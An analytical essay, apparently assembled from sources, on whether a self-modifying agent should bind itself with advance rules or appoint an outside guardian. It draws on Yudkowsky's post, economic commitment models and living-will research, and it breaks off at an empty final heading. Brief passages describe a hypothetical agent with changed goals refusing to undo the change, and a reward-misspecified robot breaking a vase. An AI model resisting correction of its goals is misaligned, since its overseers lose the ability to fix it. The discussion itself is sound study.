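# Appointing an outside guardian to restrain an agent that can change itself

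## The proposal and the objection to it

A self-modifying agent is a person or machine that can change its own values, beliefs, abilities or decision procedure. Software that rewrites its own code is the clearest example. People modify themselves to a lesser degree when they take drugs that alter mood or motivation, and writers on the far future often assume that people will one day edit their brains directly. After most bad decisions, people can still see the mistake and want to undo it, but a bad edit to one's own mind may also remove the regret. Someone who deletes their concern for their children will judge the result without that concern, and may see nothing wrong. They may then refuse to reverse the edit, so a brief lapse in judgment can do permanent harm.

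An agent that sees this coming can protect itself in two ways. It can write an advance restriction, a rule it fixes before it knows the situation the rule will govern, such as "no changes to my goals" or "no change that takes effect in under a month". Or it can appoint a guardian (sometimes called a "regulator" or "overseer"), an outside party with the power to forbid or undo some of the agent's choices, including its changes to itself. The appointing self is the agent when it makes either arrangement, and the later self is the same agent afterwards, when it may have changed and the restrictions apply to it. Critics of the guardian raise the relocation objection, which is that choosing the right guardian is as hard as choosing the right restrictions, so the appointing self has only moved its problem.

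### Ulysses and his crew

The simplest case is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Homer's Odysseus) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they tie him tighter, then let him go once the ship is clear of the Sirens. Ulysses giving the order is the appointing self, Ulysses begging for release is the later self, and the crew are the guardian.

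But the crew are a very limited kind of guardian. Ulysses's order is itself an advance restriction, because it names one thing he might do and fixes the response. The crew supply the physical force to carry it out. Ulysses left almost nothing to their judgement except when to untie him. They could hold him only because the wax kept them from hearing the song that overpowered him.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the story the standard illustration of self-restraint in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision in order to make it more likely that one will carry out another decision later. Two of his further conditions bear on guardians. The earlier decision must start a causal process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count, however firm. The earlier decision must also meet less resistance than the later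 one would have met without it. Ulysses can easily let himself be tied up in calm water, but he could not make himself sit still while hearing the song.

Elster's definition covers both ropes and a crew. It does not distinguish between a person who fixes the rule and a person who hands the decision to somebody else, and much of the dispute is about whether that distinction is worth making.

Ulysses's case is easier in one respect, because he recovers his usual mind when the song stops and then has every reason to thank the men who ignored his pleas to be untied. An edit need not wear off, so a self-modifying agent may never recover its usual mind.

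### The post and the novel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality, took up that harder case in "Devil's Offers", a blog post of 25 December 2008 from his series on what sort of future would be worth living in. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, reprinted a summary that describes the danger as a single failure of resolve, at any point in a person's life, that ends in permanent addiction or a poor edit of their own brain.

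Yudkowsky's example was *The Golden Age* (2002), the first volume of a science-fiction trilogy by John C. Wright. Wright sets it tens of thousands of years from now, in a solar system whose people are nearly all immortal and immensely rich. Superintelligent machines called Sophotechs do what people ask, including altering a customer's brain. The first law of this society is that it forbids no peaceful activity, so people may harm themselves as long as they harm nobody else.

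On the day that the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father Helion explains to him what the law permits. An angry or foolish adult can destroy his own memory, judgement or free will in a moment. Nobody may force a cure on him, and his friends can only watch. Phaethon answers that he cannot be a child and an adult at once, and that anyone free to make his own successes must be free to make his own mistakes. Helion thinks "mistake" is a quaint word for such a disaster. The society's one precaution is a set of tests that people must pass before they receive an adult's powers. Most members of Phaethon's house may not attempt them before their eighties, and most fail the first time. The tests do not protect someone who passes them and then acts rashly two centuries later.

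The plot itself centers on an edit of this kind. According to Kirkus Reviews, Phaethon discovers that he remembers nothing of the previous five hundred years, then learns that he had agreed to lock those memories away. He will inherit an estate if he leaves them alone for ninety days. He is living under terms that his earlier self accepted, and he can no longer remember why.

Yudkowsky admired the book but objected to the world in it. People there must be stern with themselves at every moment of a very long life, and even those strong enough to do this may not want to have to. But he called it the great flaw that the Sophotechs put temptations in front of people who would have been at much less risk if left alone. *[SEQ RERUN] Harmful Options* summarises his preceding post, which laid the basis for this objection by arguing that offering someone more choices can harm them, either because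 they will predictably pick a worse one or because refusing is itself a burden. One can imagine a Devil who makes a person miserable purely by making offers that the person never accepts.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to leave people free to change themselves but stop helping them do it. No Sophotech would edit a person's neurons and no shop would sell the package, so anyone who wanted the change would have to learn enough neuroscience to make it themselves. He hoped that anyone clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to decide against it. The more dangerous the change, the harder he wanted it to be. People would have to do their own engineering for a dangerous change and their own science for a very dangerous one. He suggested that a singleton, a single power with the final say over the whole world, might even be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields. He compared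 the arrangement to gravity, which stops people from floating off into space. Nobody resents gravity as tyranny, since a person who studies hard enough can build a spaceship.

Readers objected to this rule. One observed that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to debug it, so the rule tests for the wrong skill. Another, Cameron, pointed out that the rule would stop people from learning from one another's errors where errors do the most harm, and would leave them to trial and error. Yudkowsky agreed that the comment was fair. He said that his experience was with AI, where naive people fail to accomplish anything and so hurt nobody. He proposed a stricter test, which would let people have the dangerous powers once they can build an AI alone on a 100-megahertz computer with one gigabyte of memory.

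A third reader, Psy-Kosh, noticed a circularity in the scheme, since a person might need some enhancement of intelligence before they could master the science that would entitle them to it. Psy-Kosh wanted an adviser with a veto, which is already close to a guardian. If someone asked it to lower their aggression, for example, it would refuse because aggression also drives ambition in that person's brain, and they already have too little ambition. It would then suggest a subtler change that achieved what the person wanted.

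### The exchange in the comments

The economist James Miller explicitly introduced guardians into the discussion. He wrote that Yudkowsky had forgotten the "Werewolf Contracts" in Wright's novel, which let characters appoint someone to "use force, if necessary, to keep the subscribing party away from addictions" and from other mental alterations they might impose on themselves. Miller argued that one moment of weakness is no longer enough to ruin the life of someone who has signed. Another commenter agreed and added that one moment is also enough for a person to approve a protection against every later lapse.

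ShardPhoenix then asked Miller whether choosing a perfect external regulator amounts to restricting yourself directly, and so leads back to the original problem. The relocation objection comes from this question. In the same comment, ShardPhoenix granted that a widely used regulator would at least be well tested, and suggested that copies of a person might vote on rescuing a copy that had gone wrong.

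Miller said no, for two reasons. First, nobody can specify in advance the right restrictions for every possible future situation, whereas a guardian can decide after seeing which situation has come about. Second, a person might want a guardian who would impose different restrictions from the ones the person would choose alone. The core of the exchange is three comments, with a few sentences from each side.

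Yudkowsky also questioned what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether the past self's judgment is better. He asked whether a Christian could sign a contract that lets the Church convert him back if he ever leaves the faith, and whether someone could agree to have his mind overwritten with an approximation of Richard Dawkins, the biologist and critic of religion, which would then be tortured forever. If the law refuses to enforce such contracts, lawmakers evidently have their own view of which states of mind are bad, and someone will ask why they don't outlaw those states directly. Yudkowsky also thought it cruel to let so much depend on a signature. Phaethon is too proud to sign, as his father was, and Yudkowsky did not think people deserve horrific punishment for being that foolish.

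Miller generally agreed about past selves, but he made an exception for temporary lapses. He wrote that his rationality went up and down, and that over an endless life it would almost certainly fall far below today's level for an hour. His present self would be the better judge of what to do in that hour. He also argued from the effort it takes to stay informed. People can safely click through long licence terms when they download software because no court would enforce a buried clause that gave all their wealth to Microsoft. If courts did enforce such clauses, everyone would have to read all the terms, and people would be better off if their past selves had already barred them from giving away too much in the fine print.

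The exception fits Ulysses very well. It fits the Christian much less well, because his change of mind may last the rest of his life and may rest on something he has learned. Miller did not say how a guardian should tell whether someone has lapsed or has learned something.

Others in the thread thought simpler restrictions, set in advance, might be enough. One suggested that a decision should take effect only after a person had held to it for ten continuous hours, or for a tenth of a lifetime. Another noted that Windows XP restores the old screen resolution after a few seconds, in case the user can no longer see the screen, and proposed similar failsafes for changes to the mind.

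A commenter called nazgulnarsil pointed out a weakness in the timed trial. An agent can use the trial to test a change in its abilities, because it can measure the result against goals that have stayed the same, but a change in goals also changes the measure. An agent that wanted paperclips and now wants staples will judge the trial by its staples, consider it a success, and decline to press "undo". The commenter also said that a change of goals counts as an infinite loss by the standards of the old ones, which was too strong. Let P be the number of paperclips and S the number of staples. Another reader replied that an agent that used to maximise P and now maximises P + 0.5S may make fewer paperclips, but only finitely fewer, and that if the weight on staples were as small as 10^-100, the change would probably make no difference. The objection to the trial holds whatever the size of the loss.

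Werewolf Contracts can have much the same problem. A later reader maintained that anyone in Wright's world may cancel one whenever he likes and then make whatever change to himself he had in mind. If that is right, someone in a weak moment only has to cancel the contract first. Whatever the novel allows, Miller's proposal needs a guardian whose power continues even when the later self wants to withdraw it. The same reader pointed to the opposite extreme in Orpheus, the richest man in history, who has altered his brain so that his values will never change, while the world has moved on without him.

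### Three versions of the objection

ShardPhoenix's one-sentence question can be read as at least three different claims. An argument that answers one of them may not answer the others, so they need separate names.

According to the knowledge version of the objection, choosing the right guardian takes the same knowledge as writing the right rules, because people can recognise a guardian who would decide well only if they know what a good decision would be.

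In the weakness version of the objection, the agent chooses its guardian with the same fallible judgement, and under the same temptations, that would have spoiled its own rules.

According to the regress version of the objection, the guardian may also err or go bad, so it needs its own guardian, and that guardian needs another.

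## Restrictions written in advance and restrictions decided later

Miller's first answer to ShardPhoenix is that a guardian can decide once the situation is known. This answer relies on the idea of a state, which means everything about a future situation that bears on which restriction would be right. Suppose someone could buy an edit that removes grief. Whether a guardian should allow it might depend on whether the person has just lost a child, whether the edit wears off, whether it also dulls affection for the living, and many other facts.

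Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The right restriction depends on the state.
2. There are too many possible states for the appointing self to work out the right restriction for each.
3. A guardian has to work out the right restriction only for the state that occurs.

If all of this is true, appointing a guardian takes much less work than writing the restrictions, as long as the guardian can see the state and judge it about as well as the agent would have when it appointed the guardian.

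Each yes-or-no fact that bears on the decision doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts produce 2^20, or 1,048,576. Someone who gave each state one minute's thought and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to get through them. A guardian who decides requests as they arrive might face only a dozen in a lifetime.

### Rules that need no list

But a rule doesn't have to list the states it covers. The five-word rule "No changes to my goals" applies in all 1,048,576 states.

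Another example is an automatic undo. The version that Yudkowsky's readers discussed fails for changes of goals, because it leaves the changed agent to decide whether to undo them. A stricter version avoids this by making every change lapse after thirty days, whatever the changed agent wants. The restored agent then studies a record of the month and decides whether to make the change again. If an agent that wanted paperclips spends a month wanting staples, it will want paperclips again when it makes that decision.

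This rule is short and covers every state, but it works badly in some of them. Thirty days is too long if the change makes people reckless, since they can give away their house in an afternoon, and too short if the benefits take a year to appear. Someone who has edited out an addiction must decide about the edit on the thirty-first day, when the craving has returned. The rule also requires an undo that the changed agent can't disable.

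The appointing self can add an exception for each of these cases, but each exception makes the rule longer. The drawback of a short rule is misfit, the gap between what it imposes and what would have been right in the state that occurs. So Miller's argument needs a weaker premise than the one about listing, namely that any rule short enough to write will fit badly in many states. How badly it fits depends on how much the right restriction varies between states. If only three of the 20 facts affect the right restriction, there are eight cases, and the appointing self can cover them on a single page.

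### A model with squared losses

A small model illustrates what determines whether the rule or the guardian is better. Let the state be a number s, such as the right dose of a mood-altering drug, measured from its average value. Somebody chooses an action a, and the appointing self wants a to equal s. The loss is (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Let s have a variance of 4, so the right dose is typically about 2 units from the average.

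| Who decides | Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The average dose, always | 4 (the variance of s) |
| Later self with bias 3 | s + 3 | 9 (the bias squared) |
| Unbiased guardian | s plus a reading error of variance 1 | 1 (the error variance) |

The later self sees the state perfectly but still does worst, because it always wants 3 units more than the appointing self would want for it. A fixed rule does not vary with the state and loses 4. The guardian makes mistakes, but they are small and not biased in either direction.

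The ranking changes with the numbers. If the later self's bias is below 2, it does better than the fixed rule, and if its bias is below 1, it also does better than the guardian and needs no restraint. If the right dose has a variance of only 0.5, the fixed rule does better than a guardian whose errors have a variance of 1. The fixed rule also does better than the guardian in the original example if the guardian's errors have a variance above 4.

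That last reversal happens only because the guardian trusts its reading too much. A guardian who knows how unreliable its reading is should move it towards the average. If V is the variance of the state and n the variance of the error, the best adjustment multiplies the reading by V/(V + n), here four fifths. The expected loss is then Vn/(V + n), here 0.8. This is less than V, the fixed rule's expected loss, for any n, so an unbiased guardian who makes this adjustment never does worse than the rule. With no useful information, it gives the average dose, as the rule would. A guardian can still do worse than the rule if it is overconfident, if it has a bias g (which adds g² to the loss), or if its fees and delays outweigh its advantage, which is 3 units in the table.

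The model averages losses across states, so it treats a good outcome in one state as making up for a bad one in another. A self-modifying agent may instead care mainly about avoiding a single irreversible edit. Such an agent may prefer a rule that is mediocre in every state to a guardian who is usually right.

### When only the later self can see the state

The guardian in the table can observe the state directly. Often a guardian can't, because the state is something like how much pain someone is in or how much they need to spend this month. Economists have worked out the best restriction to write in advance for that situation.

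In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos considered a person who must divide an income between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Before choosing, the person learns θ, which measures how much spending now is worth to them and might be high because they are ill or their boiler has broken. The appointing self values the result at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W convert money into well-being. The later self values it at θU(c) + βW(k), where β is between 0 and 1. The two selves agree about the person's present needs, but the later self gives the future too little weight, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

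Amador and colleagues point out that if an outside party could observe and verify θ, the person could sign a contract that fixed the right spending for every value of θ, and temptation would do no harm. When only the later self knows θ, the appointing self can only decide which combinations of spending and saving to allow. The later self may overspend if every combination is allowed, but it can't use what it knows about θ if only one is.

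They proved that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings. A later self with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose that θ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and that β is 0.6. A later self with θ = 0.8 then spends like an untempted person with θ = 1.33. That need is within the possible range, so one can't tell from the spending alone whether need or temptation lies behind it. A later self with θ = 1.2 spends like an untempted person with θ = 2, which is above the possible range. Every later self with θ above 0.9 would likewise spend more than any possible need could justify, so the appointing self gains nothing by letting them choose different amounts and does best to hold them all to the same minimum.

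The best minimum starts to bind even below 0.9. It binds from the point θp at which θp/β equals the average θ of everyone at or above θp. If all values from 0.5 to 1.5 are equally likely, a β of 0.6 puts θp at about 0.64, and the minimum binds in 86 percent of cases. With a β of 0.9, it binds in only 27 percent. People can impose such a rule on themselves by putting part of their money in an account they can't open until later.

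Whether the later self should be completely free above the minimum depends on how often the different needs arise. Amador and colleagues found that it should be, as long as the probability density of θ doesn't fall too steeply as θ rises towards θp. If f is the density, θf′(θ)/f(θ) must not drop below −(2 − β)/(1 − β), which is −3 when β is one half. If it does, a more complicated restriction, such as one that also forbids certain middling amounts, is better than any simple minimum. If there are only two possible needs and β is no higher than the smaller need divided by the larger, the temptation is so strong that the appointing self should allow just one combination.

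This result weakens the argument from many states. A minimum-savings rule is a single number, but people who save more than the minimum still adjust their spending to their needs, because the later self has the information the rule lacks. The same happens in the squared-loss model if the appointing self caps the dose and leaves the later self free below the cap. Suppose that s is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3.46 and 3.46, which gives it the variance of 4. With a bias of 3, the best cap is 0.46 and the expected loss is 3.80, hardly better than the fixed rule, because the later self hits the cap almost every time. When the bias is small, a cap can work about as well as a guardian. With a bias of 1, the best cap is 2.46 and the expected loss is 0.81, practically the same as that of the careful guardian.

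A restriction written in advance works only if the appointing self knows how the later self will err. A minimum savings balance is enough for people who are tempted to overspend, because the error is known. An agent that can rewrite its own goals may go wrong in a way its earlier self never considered. For example, it might lose interest in its children, which a spending limit would not prevent.

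### A rule with a checker

Many real rules set a limit and a procedure for exceeding it. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied this arrangement by adding an audit to the kind of problem Amador and colleagues had examined. The later self can request the audit, which costs something and reveals the state exactly. Under a rule they call a threshold with an escape clause, the later self may take any action up to a cap without asking anyone. If the state is extreme enough, the later self may request an audit and receive the action the appointing self would have wanted in that state. The later self gains nothing by requesting an audit and exaggerating, because the audit reveals the true state.

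Halac and Yared proved that a rule of this form is best if audits are cheap enough and worth using. The audit gives people with extreme needs what they should have, and it allows a tighter cap on everyone else because the cap no longer has to leave room for emergencies.

They also proved that auditing every case is never best, however little loss an audit adds. For example, suppose in the squared-loss model that the later self again has a bias of 3, s is again spread evenly, and a perfect audit adds 1 unit of loss. Auditing every case then gives a loss of 1. The best threshold with an escape clause leaves the lowest 29 percent of states unaudited and caps the dose in all of them at −2.46. The cap is never wrong by more than 1 unit in that band, so the misfit never adds more loss than an audit would, and the expected loss falls to 0.81. If an audit adds 4 units of loss, auditing every case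 is no better than the fixed rule. The combined rule then audits only 42 percent of states and has an expected loss of 2.46.

When audits cost more, the best rule may be to audit only people whose needs fall in the middle of the range and let those with greater needs act without an audit. But people in the middle would then be tempted to claim greater needs to escape the audit, so the appointing self has to let both groups take more than they should. It must also keep to those generous terms after an audit has shown them to be wasteful. Halac and Yared found that if it can't commit itself to such outcomes, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

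Several of the rules they describe have this form. Most pension plans require a minimum amount of saving but waive it for people who can document special conditions. Germany's limit on government borrowing once had an exception for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 the exception has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan for repaying the extra debt.

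A self-modifying agent could adopt the same scheme by making small edits freely and taking large ones to a guardian. The guardian would then have far less to do than the one Miller imagined, and the advance rule would need to cover only the easy cases. However, the main results assume a perfect audit, and a person's reasons for wanting a different mind are harder to inspect than a storm-damaged town.

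### Gaps left for someone else to fill

People who write contracts face the same choice between settling a matter now and leaving it for later. Economists call an agreement a complete contingent contract if it fixes what each side must do and will receive in every state. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why people rarely write one. They can't think of everything that might happen, drafting a clause for each contingency costs more than it is worth, and a court could never observe or verify some facts.

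People would write complete contracts if they could overcome all these limitations. But the legal and economic literature also describes contracts that people leave incomplete on purpose, because they expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gap later with better information. This is Miller's argument applied to courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, applied it to artificial intelligence. The designers of an AI system often give it a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and like the drafters of a contract, they cannot foresee every state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

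They illustrated the point with a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers didn't think to include vases in the reward, so when a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid only to carry boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and customs fill the gap, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and that other people would blame her.

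The mover in this example behaves well because she can predict what a court or an employer would decide, even though no court ever hears a case. A guardian can likewise affect choices it never reviews, as long as the agent can predict its decisions. The designers also could not have solved the problem by adding a rule about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield first imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, so nobody cares about the vase. They then imagine that the vase is sacred to those same people, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery.

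Leaving gaps also causes problems. A court can't take account of a fact it can't establish, so some gaps stay open no matter who is supposed to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which an agent makes less effort to learn about its situation when a well-informed superior may overrule it. A person with a vigilant guardian might likewise stop thinking hard about their own edits.

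In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared the work involved in deciding what a law requires before people act and afterwards. In his terms, lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets its content later, when a court decides what was excessive. A rule takes more work to produce, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or predict how a court will apply it. Rules are therefore worth the extra work for conduct that recurs often in much the same form, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

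Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write, a guardian's decision takes two hours longer than looking up the rule, and both give equally good answers. Using the guardian then takes less time overall if there are fewer than 50 decisions. Someone who adjusts their mood every morning would pass that number within two months, so they should write a rule. If a decision comes up only once a century, such as whether to weaken one's attachment to one's family, it should be left to a guardian. The difference between guardians and rules shrinks with use, because a guardian who decides many similar cases builds up precedents that people can follow like rules.

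### Living wills and health-care proxies

Both arrangements are widely used in medicine. People who fear that illness will leave them unable to make decisions can sign an advance directive, and Shapiro (2023) distinguishes two main types. An instructional directive, such as a living will, describes the care the person wants. A proxy directive names one or more people to make the decisions. The first type corresponds to a restriction written in advance, and the second to appointing a guardian. The comparison isn't exact, because many patients are unconscious when their directives are applied and have no present wishes to override.

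Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, made the best-known case against living wills. They listed five conditions for living wills to work. People must have one, decide what treatment they would want, and express it accurately and clearly. The document must then reach the decision-makers, who must understand and follow it. Even if each condition held independently in 80% of cases, all five would hold in only about a third.

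After decades of encouragement, about 18 percent of Americans had a living will. In one group of dialysis patients, everyone thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 percent had one. People's choices also shifted with the wording of the question. When researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways, 12 percent wanted it after a negative description and 30 percent after a positive one. Of the 201, 77 percent changed their minds at least once when only the description changed.

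Preferences also shift over time. Fagerlin and Schneider cited an analysis of eleven studies of people's wishes about life-sustaining treatment, which found that 71 percent of those wishes stayed the same, with a range of 57 to 89 percent across the studies. The rest changed, sometimes within two years. People often failed to notice that their views had changed, so they had no reason to revise the document.

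Deciding in advance can still make sense when a person's wishes are unstable. Fagerlin and Schneider mention a study in which patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and returned almost to its old level three to six months later. This looks like the temporary lapse Miller wanted protection from, and an instruction written beforehand might have represented those patients better than what they said at the time. But healthy people often think they would rather die than live with a disability, then want to live once they become disabled. Following their earlier instruction would do harm, because they have learned something since writing it.

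Later research has been more favorable to living wills. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed the studies of stability again in 2014. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 percent of preferences were stable, and seriously ill patients' preferences were more stable than those of healthy older people. Maria Silveira and colleagues (2010) examined the deaths of Americans aged 60 or over. Among those who needed a decision made but could no longer make it themselves, two thirds had an advance directive of some kind. According to relatives and others who knew them, 83 percent of those whose living wills asked for limited care received it, and 97 percent of those who asked only for comfort care received that. These figures can't show that the documents caused the treatment, since doctors might have chosen the same care without them.

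Fagerlin and Schneider could still imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is close, and whose wishes are specific and strong. In the squared-loss model, the state hardly varies for such a patient. Patients also seem to prefer a directive that covers a narrower range of situations. Singer, Thiel and colleagues (1997), in *The HIV-Specific Advance Directive*, gave 101 people with HIV both a general living will and one written for their disease, and 78 preferred the specific one.

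TIME's *The Trouble With Do Not Resuscitate* reported that Fagerlin and Schneider thought it better to give a relative or trusted friend a durable power of attorney, the legal document that appoints a proxy. Their argument against living wills is therefore partly an argument for guardians, and it relies on the same reason as Miller's, that people can't foresee the situations they will be in.

### How well proxies guess, and what that measures

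Proxies are often wrong about what patients want. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 151 imaginary medical situations. Patients said which treatments they would want in each situation, and their proxies separately guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the proxies were right 68 percent of the time. Proxies the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

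*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial of whether a patient's advance directive helps a proxy predict the patient's wishes. The trial recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each of whom chose a proxy, usually a husband, wife or child. The proxies predicted the patients' wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. One group worked without any document. In the other four groups, the proxy first read a directive the patient had completed, which either gave instructions for particular situations or described the patient's general values, and half of these pairs also discussed it. None of the four versions significantly improved the accuracy of the predictions for any illness or treatment. Discussion made some pairs feel that the proxy understood the patient better, which is worrying if the feeling was wrong.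 Trials of longer interviews, in which a trained facilitator talks to the patient and proxy about the patient's own disease, have been more successful at improving proxies' understanding.

The 68 percent accuracy of proxies' guesses means little without a comparison. If 80 percent of patients refuse a treatment, someone who always guesses "refuse" is right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A more useful comparison is with the 71 percent of wishes that stayed the same in the studies Fagerlin and Schneider cited. The two figures come from different studies and different questions, but they suggest that a living will a year or two old may match a patient's current wishes about as often as a proxy's guess does.

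But the argument from many states depends on the guardian knowing the state, not on the guardian knowing the appointing self's wishes better than that self does. In the prediction studies, the patient and the proxy answer questions about the same short description, so the proxy has no information that the patient lacks. At a real bedside, the proxy learns the diagnosis, sees how the patient responds to treatment, and can question the doctors. The patient could do none of this when writing a living will years earlier. The studies therefore measure the proxy's disadvantage in knowing the patient's wishes, but not the proxy's advantage in knowing the situation. To show that living wills are better, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of each arrangement in situations that the patient had not foreseen.

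They would also need a standard for what counts as a good decision. The patient's answer to a questionnaire is a doubtful standard, because rewording the question can easily change the answer. Asking patients afterwards whether the proxy chose well is rarely possible, because many have died and others have not regained the capacity to judge.

Many patients don't ask their proxies to predict their choices accurately. Fagerlin and Schneider report on two large studies of hospital patients, in which 78.0 percent (SUPPORT) and 70.8 percent (HELP) preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. A proxy who departs from such a patient's earlier answer isn't necessarily failing. This doesn't prove that proxies decide well, though, because patients may defer out of trust in their families or to spare them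 the guilt of disobeying an instruction.

Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 mentally competent dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway their doctor and proxy should have to override that choice if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would allow no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot, and 31 percent complete leeway. A hospital that treated every living will as binding would therefore go against the wishes of the 61 percent who would allow some leeway, while treating them all as advice would go against the wishes of the other 39 percent. A directive can avoid both mistakes if it names a proxy, gives instructions, and states how far the proxy may depart from them.

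## Whether choosing a guardian is the same as choosing the restrictions

A patient who gives a proxy complete leeway must still choose the proxy. According to the knowledge version of the relocation objection, choosing well requires all the knowledge the patient would have needed to write good instructions. ShardPhoenix gave no argument for this claim, but there is a serious one.

### The argument from equivalence

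A function, in the mathematical sense, assigns one output to each input. One can treat a guardian as a function whose inputs are states and whose outputs are restrictions, with "no restriction" as one possible output. A rulebook is a function of the same kind. If a guardian and a rulebook would impose the same restriction in every state, it makes no difference to the agent which of them it lives under. Call the guardian's function g, and let f be the function that gives the right restriction in every state. The argument then has three steps:

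1. Choosing the right guardian means choosing one whose g is the same as f.
2. To do that, the appointing self must know what f is.
3. Anyone who knows what f is could have written it down as rules.

If all this is true, anyone who can choose the right guardian doesn't need one. Miller's point about the number of states doesn't refute the argument. Writing out f would take too long, but comparing g with f state by state would take just as long.

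Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why he tried to work out what a benevolent AI would choose in hard moral cases, if the answer to any disagreement would be that the AI is wiser than its critics. If Yudkowsky meant to choose between AI designs by how well they matched his intuitions about those cases, other people had reason to worry about his intuitions. Anyone who tests a guardian case by case has the same problem, because the test relies on the judgement that the guardian was supposed to improve on.

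### Choosing by description

The argument fails because it confuses two ways to "know what f is". A person can know a function's outputs, or can know only a description that fits that function and no other. For example, people can understand the phrase "the ten-thousandth prime number", which describes exactly one number, without knowing that the number is 104,729. The appointing self needs to know the outputs to write the rules, but it can choose a guardian using only a description that picks out a good one.

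Suppose someone who barely knows the rules of chess has to hire a player to win a game for them. Chess federations rate players by their past results, and under the usual formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. The person can look up the ratings and hire the stronger player, but they couldn't write down the moves in advance. If they could predict every move the player would make, they could play just as well themselves.

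The right moves also depend on what the opponent does, which nobody knows before the game. A guardian will likewise have information that doesn't exist when the agent appoints it, such as the side effects of a drug that nobody has invented yet. Even if g already has an output for that state, the appointing self can't look it up, because it can't describe the state.

Philosophers call this kind of choice the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should decide which of several rival experts is most credible. They can try to settle the disputed question themselves or try to judge how reliable each expert is. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors had very good reasons to prefer judging the experts, since training gives an expert a large advantage over a layperson on the question itself. The knowledge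 version of the objection leaves out this option, because it rests on the assumption that the only way to assess a guardian is to work out the right answers and compare them with the guardian's.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policymakers judge experts by asking whether their arguments make sense, which of them seems more credible, who has the numbers on their side, whether any of them have relevant interests or biases, and what their track records are. Someone choosing a guardian could ask whether a candidate earns money from selling edits, or how the candidate's earlier clients have fared, without knowing what the right restriction would be in any future state.

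These questions don't always have useful answers. As *evaluating expertise a clear box model* points out, a track record may be incomplete or may not exist yet, which is likely for the first guardians of people who can edit their own minds. *No Trespassing!* also questions whether laypeople reliably reach better justified beliefs by judging the experts. If they don't, choosing a guardian is hard, but the knowledge version depends on the stronger claim that it is as hard as writing the restrictions. A patient who can't tell which of two surgeons is better should still prefer either of them to operating on himself.

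### The criterion for a good guardian

The objection is still partly right. Someone who hires a chess player knows what the player is for, because the rules define a win and any spectator can see one. No rules define success for a guardian, so the self that appoints one has to supply its own criterion.

Whether clients are glad afterwards about what their guardian did is an unreliable test of the guardian, because a self-modifying agent can change what it is glad about. For example, if a guardian let every client delete their capacity for discontent, all of its clients would be satisfied.

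The criterion must also work in states that nobody foresaw. Two friends might each refuse every edit that the appointing self can think to ask about, one because she wants the agent to be safe and the other because he wants it to stay exactly as it is. If the agent later develops a brain disease that only a personality-altering edit can stop, the first friend would allow the edit and the second would forbid it, although no question the appointing self could think to ask would have revealed this difference.

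Asking the guardian more questions does little to show how it will decide cases it wasn't asked about. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states and the guardian must either allow or forbid an edit in each. After the agent has checked the guardian's answers in 50 states, 2^950 combinations of answers are still possible for the rest. The agent can narrow these down only by assuming something about why the guardian answers as it does. This is why people who appoint a medical proxy care about a candidate's motives and character as well as the candidate's opinions about particular treatments.

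Psy-Kosh imagines an adviser that judges a requested edit by the person's own standards, which suggests a better criterion than gladness. A person could ask for a guardian who allows a change only if it achieves what the person wants by the standards they held before the change. This criterion doesn't name specific edits, so it can apply to edits that nobody has invented yet. But it is vague where the person's standards conflict, and it protects mistaken standards along with sound ones. If the person gets the criterion wrong when appointing the guardian, the guardian may repeat the mistake in every decision.

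### A perfect guardian and an adequate one

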